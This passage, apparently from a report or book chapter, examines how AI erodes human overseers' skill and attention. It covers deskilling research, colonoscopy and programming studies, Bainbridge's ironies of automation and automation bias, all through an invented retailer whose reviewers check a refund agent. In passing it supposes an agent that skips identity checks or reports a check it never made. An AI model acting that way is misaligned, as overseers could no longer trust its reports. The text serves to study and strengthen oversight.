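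His reply is hard to test, because he can attribute any rise in measured skill to a lower standard. The historical evidence is mixed. In England the share of unskilled workers roughly doubled, to 39% by 1850, but the Industrial Revolution also created work for skilled mechanics and machine builders. Whether one finds deskilling depends partly on whether one follows a single trade or the whole workforce. A hand trade may decline while new occupations elsewhere make the workforce more skilled overall, so an overseer can learn little from the average about what AI will do to her own job.

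### Enabling and coercive procedures

Braverman and Taylor agreed that writing down how to do a job moves control from the worker to the manager. Adler and Borys (1996) dispute this in *Two Types of Bureaucracy*. They review studies of formalisation, the extent of written rules, procedures and instructions, and find conflicting results. In an electronics firm and a radio station, employees in more formalised departments had more stress and absence and less job satisfaction. Among forest rangers and physicians, formal procedures were associated with greater satisfaction, and in several other occupations they reduced uncertainty about what the job required. Adler and Borys conclude that researchers had measured how many rules people worked under but neglected what kind of rules they were.

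They call a procedure enabling if it helps employees master their tasks, and coercive if managers use it to extract effort and compliance. They took the idea from equipment design, where a designer can build a machine for users who will understand and fix it, or for users the designer doesn't trust to touch it. Four features separate the two kinds of procedure, and the table applies each to a checklist for the retailer's reviewers.

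| Feature | Enabling checklist | Coercive checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | A reviewer who finds a faulty check can correct it or get it corrected | Reviewers apply the check as written, and managers treat a departure as misconduct |
| Internal transparency | The list gives the reason for each check | The list gives the checks without reasons |
| Global transparency | Reviewers know how a case reached them and what follows from their verdict | Reviewers know only their own step |
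| Flexibility | Reviewers may add or skip checks when a case calls for it | Reviewers need permission to depart from the list |

Two retailers could therefore use the same twelve checks and have very different workplaces. Adler had studied a car factory in Fremont, California, that General Motors and Toyota ran together. Workers there used Taylor's techniques without his planning department. They timed one another with stopwatches and wrote the standard method for their own jobs, each of which took about a minute. But a procedure can be enabling in how people do a task and still be coercive in how much of it they must do. Mike Parker and Jane Slaughter, two critics of the factory, called its system "management by stress" because workers could improve the method but had little say over the pace.

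Adler later argued in *The Sociological Ambivalence of Bureaucracy* that employees who find a bureaucracy enabling usually find it coercive at the same time. The four features are therefore more useful for questioning a particular rule than for sorting whole workplaces. Their use in oversight is also limited, because Adler and Borys wanted to explain how employees feel about procedures, and reviewers who like their checklist may still miss bad refunds. When a trained model picks the cases, even an organiser willing to explain the choices may have no reasons to give the reviewers.

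### What remains of Braverman's thesis

Braverman's three steps describe well how an organiser can take control of a job, but they don't hold in every case. Employers sometimes stop after the first step or leave difficult work to people they trust, and workers sometimes write the rules themselves. The steps also don't guarantee that the organiser learns what the workers knew, as the developers of numerical control discovered when their programs fell short.

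His claim that control and skill decline together is less well supported. Alan Felstead, Duncan Gallie and Francis Green compared surveys of British workers from 1992 and 2001 and found that jobs had on average become more complex, while workers reported less discretion over how to do them. The surveys relied on workers' ratings of their own jobs and don't show who gained the discretion they lost. Still, if taking decisions away from people always made their work simpler, we would expect the opposite result. An overseer's job could change in the same way. She might have to learn statistics, the workings of several AI tools and a new body of regulation, but have less say than before over which cases she examines.

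Skill can also fall without any plan to weaken the workers. The manager who halved the cost of refund reviews in the wage calculation wanted to save £800 a day, and would gladly have kept five all-round reviewers at the same price. Braverman accepted that competition forces employers to divide work whether or not they want to. In the English watch trade, work was divided across many workshops, and no single employer had planned the division. Babbage cited evidence given to a House of Commons committee that the trade had 102 branches, each with its own apprentices. A boy learned only his master's branch and could not work in another without further training. The one exception was the watch-finisher, who put the parts together. A retailer that trains its clerks only to collect records, and never replaces its last all-round reviewer, will have no equivalent of the watch-finisher, even if no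 manager ever decided to do without one.

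## Deskilling of jobs and of people

People use "deskilling" to describe jobs that require less skill, workers who never learn a skill, and experts who lose one through lack of practice. A boy who learned only one branch of the watch trade is an example of the first two. His job required less skill than that of a craftsman who could make every part, and he never learned to make a whole watch. The three kinds of deskilling have different causes, and showing that each has happened takes different evidence.

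### Four meanings of the word

A job is deskilled when the work requires less skill than it used to. The retailer's clerks, for example, only collect records, while the all-round reviewers who used to do this work also judged them. A job can be deskilled without any worker losing skill, so a fraud investigator who takes a clerk's post still has her old skill on the first day. Researchers can look for this change in job descriptions, pay and the length of training, without testing workers.

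Loss of skill is a change in a person, as when a reviewer who could once follow a full record no longer can. To show this, a researcher has to measure the same person's unaided work at two times and rule out other reasons for the difference. Comparing heavy and light users of AI at a single time is not enough, because people who were less skilled to begin with may rely on it more. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) makes this point about surveys that link heavier AI use with lower critical-thinking scores.

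A newcomer may never develop the skill, because AI does the work that would have taught her. Testing her at two different times will not show a decline if she never had the skill, but comparing her with newcomers who learned without AI can show the gap. Her employer may not notice that she lacks the skill, because her work can look the same as an experienced colleague's when she uses the tool.

Finally, a job may come to need a different kind of skill. A reviewer who used to search the payments database may now need to know what the summarising tool tends to leave out. This is a loss if someone still needs the old skill. In oversight someone usually does, because they have to read the full record to find out what a summary left out.

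These changes can happen together. The retailer might ask its reviewers to learn statistics and new regulations, so that the job needs more skill, while the older reviewers forget how to read a record and the recruits never learn how.

### Experienced workers

Colonoscopy is one of the few kinds of work in which researchers have compared experts' unaided performance before and after they began to use AI. The doctor inspects the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen as she looks. Doctors' performance is usually measured by their adenoma detection rate, the proportion of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

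Four Polish centres introduced such a tool at the end of 2021, in a trial that switched it on or off according to the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. It left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, when the doctors were still getting used to the tool. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the tool arrived and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for this fall of six percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, though not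 by a statistically significant amount, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

Once the tool was in place, the date determined which patients had AI, but the comparison between the two periods was not randomised, and other things changed as well. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the heavier workload might explain the lower detection rate. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which would have helped to test this. The fall in detection remained after they adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

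Osmani also asked whether doctors with so much experience could lose a skill in three months, or had only changed their habits. In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that the doctors might be reallocating their skill. A doctor who expects the tool to point out growths may watch each frame less closely and spend more effort on exposing the whole lining of the bowel, or on judging which growths matter. She may also pay less attention without losing any skill. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations from a loss of skill using the detection rate. In their published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described the study as hypothesis-generating.

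Yuichi Mori also took part in a Norwegian trial that tested whether doctors performed worse after they stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% before AI to 39.5% with it, and was 36.3% after its removal. After adjustment for differences between the patients, neither group's performance after the removal differed significantly from its performance before AI.

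Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Performance might fall during a period of AI use and recover afterwards, which would fit a change of habit better than a lasting loss of skill. But the Norwegian trial does not rule out a lasting loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of roughly five points, almost as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors had on average 17 more months of practice by the last phase, and what they learned in that time could have hidden a loss. Three of them also performed 25 examinations or fewer in that phase. Evidence from the rest of medicine is even more limited. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

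*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm whose employees had long relied on their software's automated functions. As their reliance grew, both the employees and the firm became complacent. The employees paid less attention to what the software was doing, did less to maintain their own competence and checked the results less carefully, which made them depend on the software more. They were still accountable for work they no longer fully understood, and neither they nor their managers necessarily noticed the problem. One case study isn't enough to establish how common this is, but it describes a plausible way for people to lose skill gradually over years, which a three-month comparison would probably miss.

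### Learners

Someone learning a task can complete it with AI and learn very little. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this in an experiment with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a code library for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with it. Shen and Tamkin randomly gave half of them a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

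The programmers with AI scored on average 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin report this as a gap of 17%, although 4.15 is closer to 15% of 27. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes using the assistant. More than half of the participants had been programming for seven years or longer, so experienced people can also fail to form a new skill. The same could happen to an experienced reviewer when the retailer brings in a new kind of agent.

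Shen and Tamkin chose quiz questions to test skills needed to supervise AI. They included debugging because programmers need it to find and explain errors in AI-written code, and code reading because people have to understand code before they can approve it. They also asked about concepts, which programmers need to judge whether the AI has used the package sensibly. They left out code writing. The gap between programmers with and without AI was largest on the debugging questions. According to Shen and Tamkin, those without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which taught them to debug. The gap was smallest on code reading, perhaps because both groups read code during the tasks. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

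Shen and Tamkin then watched screen recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| What the programmers did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write the code and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had the AI debug or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
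| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

Programmers in the last three rows learned far more than the others, and those who asked only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than those who pasted in the AI's code. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or capable from the start. The highest score also comes from only two people. The table is good evidence that people can learn while using AI, but it doesn't prove that telling the other programmers to ask for explanations would have raised their scores.

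The experiment also covered only one session, with the quiz right after it, so it doesn't show whether the gap would close after a month of working with Trio. The chat assistant is old by current standards. Its users had to decide what to ask and apply the answer, whereas a coding agent can carry out the whole task. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with agents, since writing a question may help them understand the task, but they didn't test this.

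In experiments on school-level tasks, people have also done worse after using AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did 48% better during practice than those without it, but 17% worse in a later exam that everyone sat unaided.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) also measured how readily people gave up. They recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped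 11%.

Part of that difference may come from how Liu and colleagues selected their sample. They excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with AI could pass this test without understanding fractions. In the second experiment they screened people with a test taken before the AI was available, and the gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%). The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had used AI solved fewer of the final problems than the others (76% against 89%) and skipped more.

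The people with AI had less practice at the kind of problem they met in the test. Liu and colleagues suggest that they may also have got used to instant answers, which made working alone feel harder. Neither is a loss of skill in the ordinary sense, because people don't forget how to do fractions in ten minutes. But an overseer who gives up halfway through a forty-page record will miss what is in the second half, even if she has the skill to review it. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately after removing the AI, so the effect might not last until the next day.

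### A model of skill under AI use

Even a manager who knows that AI will erode a worker's skill may decide to use it. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, explain why with a mathematical model. A worker has a skill level S, which is what she can produce without AI, and a maximum potential P. A decision-maker chooses u, the share of the work done with AI, between 0 and 1. Skill grows towards the worker's potential when she works alone and decays when she relies on AI, which gives:

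change in S per unit of time = κ × [P × (1 − u) − S]

The constant κ (kappa) sets how fast people learn and forget. Skill stops changing at P × (1 − u), where the bracket equals zero, so someone who uses AI for half her work ends up with half her potential skill.

Her output has two parts, the work she does herself and the work she does with AI:

output = (1 − u) × S + (α + βS − γu) × u

Here α (alpha) is what the AI contributes regardless of who uses it, and β (beta) measures how much the AI's value depends on the user's skill. The last term, which contains γ (gamma), makes each additional use of AI less valuable, because people hand over the easiest tasks first. In the simplest case, β is 1 and output becomes S + αu − γu².

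In this invented example, a fully skilled reviewer at the retailer decides 100 cases correctly each week without AI, so P is 100 and S starts at 100. The other values are κ = 0.3 per year, α = 125 and γ = 100. A patient manager, who values output a year from now at about 90% of the same output today, does best in the model by using AI for a quarter of the work. A manager under pressure to show results this year, who values next year's output at only about 41%, does best by using it for half. The table gives the reviewer's skill and her output with AI, in correctly decided cases per week.

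| Time since adoption | Skill, AI for a quarter | Output, AI for a quarter | Skill, AI for half | Output, AI for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 125 | 100 | 138 |
| 1 year | 94 | 119 | 87 | 125 |
| 2 years | 89 | 114 | 77 | 115 |
| 5 years | 81 | 106 | 61 | 99 |
| In the long run | 75 | 100 | 50 | 88 |

The impatient manager gets more output than his patient colleague for the first two years. After about four and a half years, the reviewer produces less with AI than she used to produce without it. Removing the tool then would at first reduce her output further, because her unaided output has fallen to little more than 60 cases. If she values the future as much as the patient manager does, the early gains and later losses under the impatient manager exactly cancel out over a long career. If AI use were any higher than half, she would have been better off if the retailer had never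 adopted the tool. Caosun and Aral call this the augmentation trap. It arises because the person who decides how much AI to use does not bear the full loss from the reviewer's reduced skill.

They also examine the case where the tool's value depends less on the user's expertise. Two workers with the same potential can then end up with very different levels of skill. The experienced one reaches her full potential, while the beginner relies on the AI so heavily that her skill falls to zero.

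The decline in skill is an assumption of the model, so the model can't be evidence for it. The equation for skill depends only on the amount of AI use, so a programmer who pastes in code loses as much skill as one who asks for an explanation of every line. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that this is too simple. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) uses a model in which workers learn both by staying involved in cases that AI helps with and by working alone when it fails. As the AI becomes more reliable, the firm has to keep workers more involved to preserve their skill, because they get less practice from failures. In the model of *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), more AI assistance always lowers skill in the long run, but output falls only if people forget fast enough. The size of the danger therefore depends on how quickly overseers forget, which the studies of doctors and programmers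 don't show.

### Work that was previously out of reach

Some people who use AI heavily describe the opposite of deskilling. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025) reports on a survey of 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers and on 53 interviews. Many said they now succeeded at tasks outside their previous expertise. Anthropic makes the tool they used, and its staff are unusually well placed to get good results from it. Still, there is no reason to doubt that they completed the work, and taking on a new kind of task gives a person a chance to learn it.

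Self-reports can't show whether they do learn it. In a study by Wiles and colleagues, which Shen and Tamkin mention, consultants without technical training did data-science tasks with AI but could not do them as well once the AI was gone. Wiles and colleagues compared the AI to an exoskeleton. Similarly, most of the less experienced Norwegian doctors' improvement was statistically detectable only while the tool was on.

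AI that lets people do work beyond their own skills is useful, and for many jobs it doesn't matter whether the skill belongs to the person or the machine. It matters more for oversight. A developer who builds her first database with an agent can produce more than before, but she may be unable to judge the result, like a reviewer who directs an audit but can't tell whether the report is right. Her own account of the project is also a poor guide to how well she could check it, because she may not know which faults to look for.

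Van de Sande and colleagues make a stronger case for treating some losses as acceptable. They argue that letting a skill weaken is harmless if the worker puts the effort to better use, but unsafe if the institution fails to preserve the abilities people need when the automation is absent or wrong. They therefore want hospitals to measure doctors' performance with AI and without it separately. At the retailer, this would mean recording how many bad refunds the reviewers catch with the summaries and how many they catch from full records. If the first number rises and the second stays the same, the reviewers have improved without losing any ability the retailer needs. If the second number falls, the retailer has to decide whether it could manage when the summaries are wrong.

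### Measuring the skill of overseers

Very little of this research measures skill at oversight. The Polish and Norwegian doctors were looking for growths in a patient, and Liu's participants were solving fraction problems. Shen and Tamkin's debugging questions come closer, because an overseer also has to find what is wrong in work that looks finished. But their short quiz covered a single package of code, while an overseer might have to read the record of an agent that worked for two days and may have reported a check it never made. The accountants were responsible for checking their software's output, which is a form of oversight, but their case comes from one firm and has no comparison group.

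An overseer also has to decide which cases deserve a closer look, notice when an agent's explanation doesn't fit the evidence, and recognise a kind of harm that nobody listed in advance. None of the studies tested these abilities, which may weaken faster or more slowly than the ability to spot a growth or fix a bug.

The retailer could test this more directly. Engineers could plant known faults in 20 of 100 full records, such as a payment without an identity check or a false statement to a customer, and ask the reviewers to find them without any tools. They could then randomly assign half of the reviewers to work from summaries and half to keep reading full records, and repeat the test with new faults after a year. New recruits would need to be a separate group, since they may never learn the skills that existing reviewers could lose. The engineers would also need to count how often reviewers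 flag records with nothing wrong in them, because a reviewer who could no longer tell good records from bad could still catch all 20 faulty ones by flagging all 100.

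## Monitoring in place of doing

A reviewer could find all 20 planted faults in a test and still miss the same kinds of fault at work. In the test, she reads every record herself and knows that some are bad. On an ordinary day, perhaps one record in 200 is bad, and a tool may already have marked it as fine. She can miss it without having lost any skill, because watching for rare mistakes in someone else's work is a different job from doing the work. Psychologists studied this in control rooms and cockpits decades before anyone supervised an AI agent.

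### Bainbridge's ironies

Many industrial plants of the early 1980s had a computer run the process and kept a human operator to step in when something went wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that this arrangement could increase the problems with the operator instead of removing them. She argued that designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can. Operators keep the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, and often nobody has considered how to help them do those tasks. Automation can therefore make the hard parts of a job harder while taking away the easy parts.

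The operator's remaining tasks are to watch that the automatic system is working and to take over when it isn't. Taking over requires practice. When an experienced operator moves a process to a new level, he makes few adjustments and the output changes smoothly, whereas a novice overcorrects and the output swings around the target. An operator who has only watched for a long time may have become a novice again. He also tends to take over when something is wrong with the process and he needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the plants of her day depended on operators who had once run the process by hand, and that their successors would lack that experience.

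While an operator controls a process, he keeps track of what it is doing, what he expects to happen next, and what he plans to do about it. This knowledge takes time to build up. Bainbridge reports that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Even a well-practiced operator lacks this knowledge if he has only been watching, so if he has to act quickly, he has very little information to act on.

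Researchers now call this knowledge situation awareness, which Mitchell and colleagues define as perceiving and understanding the relevant state of one's surroundings. In the out-of-the-loop problem, people tend to lose situation awareness when they go from taking part in a process to receiving information about it, and they then perform badly if they have to step in. This can affect a skilled person on her first day with a new tool, but she can recover within the hour if she has time to study the case.

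Bainbridge thought that part of monitoring was humanly impossible. Experiments on vigilance had shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can no longer keep their visual attention on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working, and operators pay little attention to a system that has run well for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

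An automatic system can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a tank springs a leak and the controller opens the inlet to keep the level steady. The level looks normal until the inlet is fully open, and by then the leak may be too large to manage. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously.

Bainbridge's most ambitious argument is that monitoring a computer's decisions can be an impossible task for a human operator. If designers can specify a decision completely, a computer will make it faster than a person and take more factors into account, so no operator can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for these decisions, it is unclear how the operator could tell.

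That conclusion is too strong for some kinds of oversight, because a result can be easier to check than to produce. A reviewer can check whether a refund went out by looking at one entry in the payments database, although she could never process a thousand refunds a minute herself. She can also check it the next morning, whereas Bainbridge's operator had to monitor the plant in real time. The argument works better for decisions that require weighing many factors at once. If the agent's fraud score combines 200 signals and the reviewer can consider only ten, she can notice that a score is surprising but can't say much more about it.

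Bainbridge's five-page paper relies on reasoning, a few earlier studies and some anecdotes, with no experiment of its own. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators switched the process to manual. She thought a job that combined boredom with heavy responsibility was among the worst kinds, especially if people had no chance to acquire the skill it required. She also concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least experience of problems. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) adds that an unskilled monitor would not know what to look for. Hiring low-paid, unskilled clerks to watch an AI agent is therefore a poor way for a retailer to save money.

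### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no alert, without checking other evidence. It leads to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system did not report it, and errors of commission, in which they follow a wrong instruction that other evidence contradicts.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both. In a simple flight simulation, eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could be wrong but said that the gauges and the map were always right. Of the 100 events that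 needed a response, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

| Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 correct responses | 71.9 correct responses |
| 6 events that the aid did not announce | 2.4 missed | 0.2 missed |
| 6 events on which the aid was wrong | 3.9 wrong instructions followed | No instructions to follow |
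| All 100 events | 88.7 correct responses | 83.7 correct responses |

The students with the aid did better overall, gaining about 11 correct responses where it was right and losing about six on the 12 events where it was silent or wrong. But they were better off without it if a mistake on one of those 12 events does more than about 1.8 times the harm of a mistake on the others. In oversight the difference could easily be that large, because the cases a tool gets wrong may include the unusual ones that reviewers are there to find.

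The students underestimated the aid, thinking on average that it had announced about 81% of events when it had announced 94%. Even so, they followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of them. So telling reviewers that a tool makes mistakes may not be enough to make them check it. However, the students were novices who took part for course credit, and the joystick demanded their attention throughout. A professional with more at stake and nothing else to do might check more often. But Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which experts also relied on AI too much, especially in work slightly outside their own field.

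### Four stages of automation

Skitka's aid detected an event, interpreted it and recommended a response. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated such work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Automation can do more or less of the work at each stage. When choosing an action, for example, it might list several options, recommend one, or go ahead unless a person objects.

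The stages correspond roughly to the steps of oversight, except that setting the standard comes before all of them.

| Stage | Step of oversight | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Choosing cases and gathering evidence | A tool picks records or fetches payment entries |
| Analysing information | Gathering evidence and judging the case | A tool condenses a record to one page or points out a missing identity check |
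| Choosing an action | Deciding what to do | A tool proposes to pass or reject the refund |
| Acting | Carrying out the decision | Software blocks the refund without asking anyone |

A "verdict" can belong to either of the two middle stages. "The agent skipped the identity check" is analysis, and the reviewer still has to decide what to do about it. "Reject this refund" is a choice of action, which she can accept without considering the reasons. The retailer's third tool belongs mainly to the later stage.

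### When the automation fails

Christopher Wickens, who helped devise the four stages, co-wrote a 2014 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) that tested whether more automation makes failures worse. Linda Onnasch was its first author. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises the findings. DOA stands for degree of automation, which is higher when a system does more at any stage or covers later stages. Across 18 experiments, a higher degree of automation went with better performance and a lighter workload while the automation worked. It also went with poorer situation awareness, and with worse performance once the automation failed. Wickens and his colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

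The meta-analysis expressed each relationship as a rank correlation, where +1 means performance improved with every step up in automation and −1 means it got worse with every step. The average was +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after a failure. In the six experiments that compared automation that only informed people with automation that also chose actions, the averages were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a failure. The likely explanation, according to the meta-analysis, is that choosing what to do keeps people aware of a situation, so they are less prepared for a failure when the system has been choosing for them.

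This suggests that the retailer risks more by adding proposed verdicts than by adding summaries. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and some of the meta-analysis's authors had run both. The method also ranked conditions by whether their differences were statistically significant, so it can't show how large the drop in performance was. The difference in risk between informing and choosing is plausible, and Bainbridge's account of how operators keep track of a process supports it, but the −0.90 figure makes it look better established than it is.

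In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning also objected that 14 of the 18 experiments used students, who had learned the task in a few hours at most. Only two of the other four tested people at their own trade, one with air traffic controllers and one with airline pilots. Jamieson and Skraaning had spent twenty years on realistic simulator studies, and they said such models had rarely predicted how professional operators performed.

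Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then reported their own test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed nuclear crews worked through realistic procedures in a simulator of a full control room. A computer system helped them carry out the procedures, with more or less automation on different runs. The crews' situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the lumberjack effect. More automation did not make them significantly worse at dealing with failures, and it did not lighten their workload, although it was expected to.

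Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the lumberjack effect, which concerns people whose assistance breaks down or misleads them. A valve in the plant failed, but the system helping the crews did not. They also questioned the measure of situation awareness, which covered whether operators knew which readings mattered most, but not whether they knew the current readings. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether it is open. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment might have missed a real difference in performance. The operators' own ratings of how out of the loop they felt did fit the lumberjack effect.

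The first of these replies is the most important for oversight, because a reviewer faces both kinds of failure. If the refund agent makes a mistake and the summary reports it accurately, she is in the position of the nuclear crews, whose results suggest that a good tool may help her or at least do no harm. If the summary omits the mistake, she is in the position the meta-analysis describes. There is little evidence on how professionals cope with this second kind of failure. Jamieson and Skraaning tabulated five studies of non-students. Only the study of air traffic controllers measured performance on the main task after the automation failed, and it found no effect of more automation.

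Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that anyone can rank complex systems by how automated they are. Several airlines revised policies that defined strict levels of automation after finding that pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in many ways. The retailer's tools can also be combined. A team might, for instance, pick its own records at random and use the tool that proposes verdicts on them. It is therefore more useful to ask how each tool affects a reviewer's attention than how automated her job is overall.

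### What each tool does to attention

Suppose the agent pays 10,000 refunds a week, of which 50 are bad, and the reviewers have time to read 200 records. If they choose records at random, they will find one bad refund a week on average, and people stop looking for events that rare. If the selection tool instead sends them 200 records that include 40 of the 50 bad refunds, one record in five is bad. The reviewers then have good reason to stay alert, and they read each record as closely as before.

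When a tool selects the cases, reviewers can therefore pay better attention to the ones they see, but the other ten bad refunds are among 9,800 records that nobody reads. If these ten share a cause that the tool doesn't recognise, the reviewers may go months without seeing an example. Because they catch so many bad refunds each week, they have little reason to suspect that they are missing a whole category. Reading records at random caught far fewer bad refunds, but it could turn up any kind of mistake.

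Summaries change what a reviewer notices. When she reads a full record, she forms expectations as she goes. If a customer writes that a parcel never arrived, she expects the agent to look up the delivery, and she notices when it issues a refund without doing so. The summary might read "Customer reported non-delivery; refund issued", which is accurate but doesn't show that the agent skipped the check. She may miss the problem even if she reads the summary with complete concentration.

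If something in the summary seems odd, she can open the full record, but she then has the same difficulty as Bainbridge's operator. She arrives at page 30 without the expectations the first 29 pages would have given her. A reviewer with eight minutes per case can find a particular fact but is unlikely to get a feel for the whole exchange.

A proposed verdict also affects attention, because the reviewer is now mainly looking for the tool's mistakes. If she handles 50 cases a day and the tool is right about 49, she is again waiting for a rare event, even when the selection tool has filled her queue with suspicious refunds. Seeing the proposal first also makes her more likely to agree with it, which Mitchell and colleagues call anchoring bias. If she accepted wrong proposals as often as Skitka's students followed wrong instructions, about three of the five mistakes in a working week would get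 past her.

Her manager might not notice. A reviewer who confirmed every proposal without reading it would be right 98% of the time, so her accuracy is almost no evidence of whether she is checking. She could protect herself by judging each case before she looks at the proposal, but then the tool would add to her work. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which people did worse with a computer's advice because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. The tool saves the retailer time to the extent that reviewers don't form their own view first.

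### Checking what an AI system has produced

Most of this evidence concerns gauges, aircraft and power plants. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) studied a task closer to the reviewers' work. In four workshops, people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science checked an AI system's marking of student tests. They received a model solution, the AI's marks and two exercises with 41 answers each. They had 20 minutes, which is less than 15 seconds per answer.

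Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches that let them choose where to look. Some tried to work out what the AI was bad at and searched for points it had awarded wrongly, some concentrated on borderline cases, and some preferred answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark. Choosing enjoyable answers may have kept them motivated, but there is no reason to expect the AI's mistakes to be in those answers. The workshops examined how people experienced the task, so they don't show which approach finds the most errors. They do suggest that people who check AI output want to choose their own cases, and the retailer's selection tool takes over that choice first.

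In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth argues that some people in this role have too much to verify, while others have too little to do. As evidence of the first problem, he cites a survey of 1,488 workers by researchers at Boston Consulting Group, in which a high degree of AI oversight was associated with 12% more mental fatigue. People who could confidently hand repetitive tasks to AI felt better. The survey can't establish that oversight caused the fatigue, since people with heavy oversight duties may have more demanding jobs in other ways.

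Language models may also make monitoring harder because they give explanations with their verdicts. Hallsworth recounts that an older instrument misled people during the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, when an indicator showed that a valve was closed but it was stuck open. An indicator gives only a reading, whereas a language model can give a wrong verdict with fluent reasons and a sensible-looking note about its own uncertainty. The reader may take these as a sign that something has already checked the work. Hallsworth offers this as a conjecture, and it would be easy to test by giving reviewers the same wrong verdicts with and without explanations.

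He adds that both problems can affect the same person on the same day and call for almost opposite responses. At the retailer, one could easily lead to the other. Reviewers who have to read too many forty-page records will get tired and complain, and their manager may give them the tool that proposes verdicts. They will then have much less to read and will spend the day waiting for the one proposal in 50 that is wrong.

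## Formal authority and effective control

The reviewer waiting for the one wrong refund proposal in 50 has full authority to reject it. Her job description gives her the final decision, and nobody at the retailer would overrule her. But a person can have this authority without having effective control, which is the ability to notice that something is wrong, judge it correctly and change the outcome.

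### Four conditions

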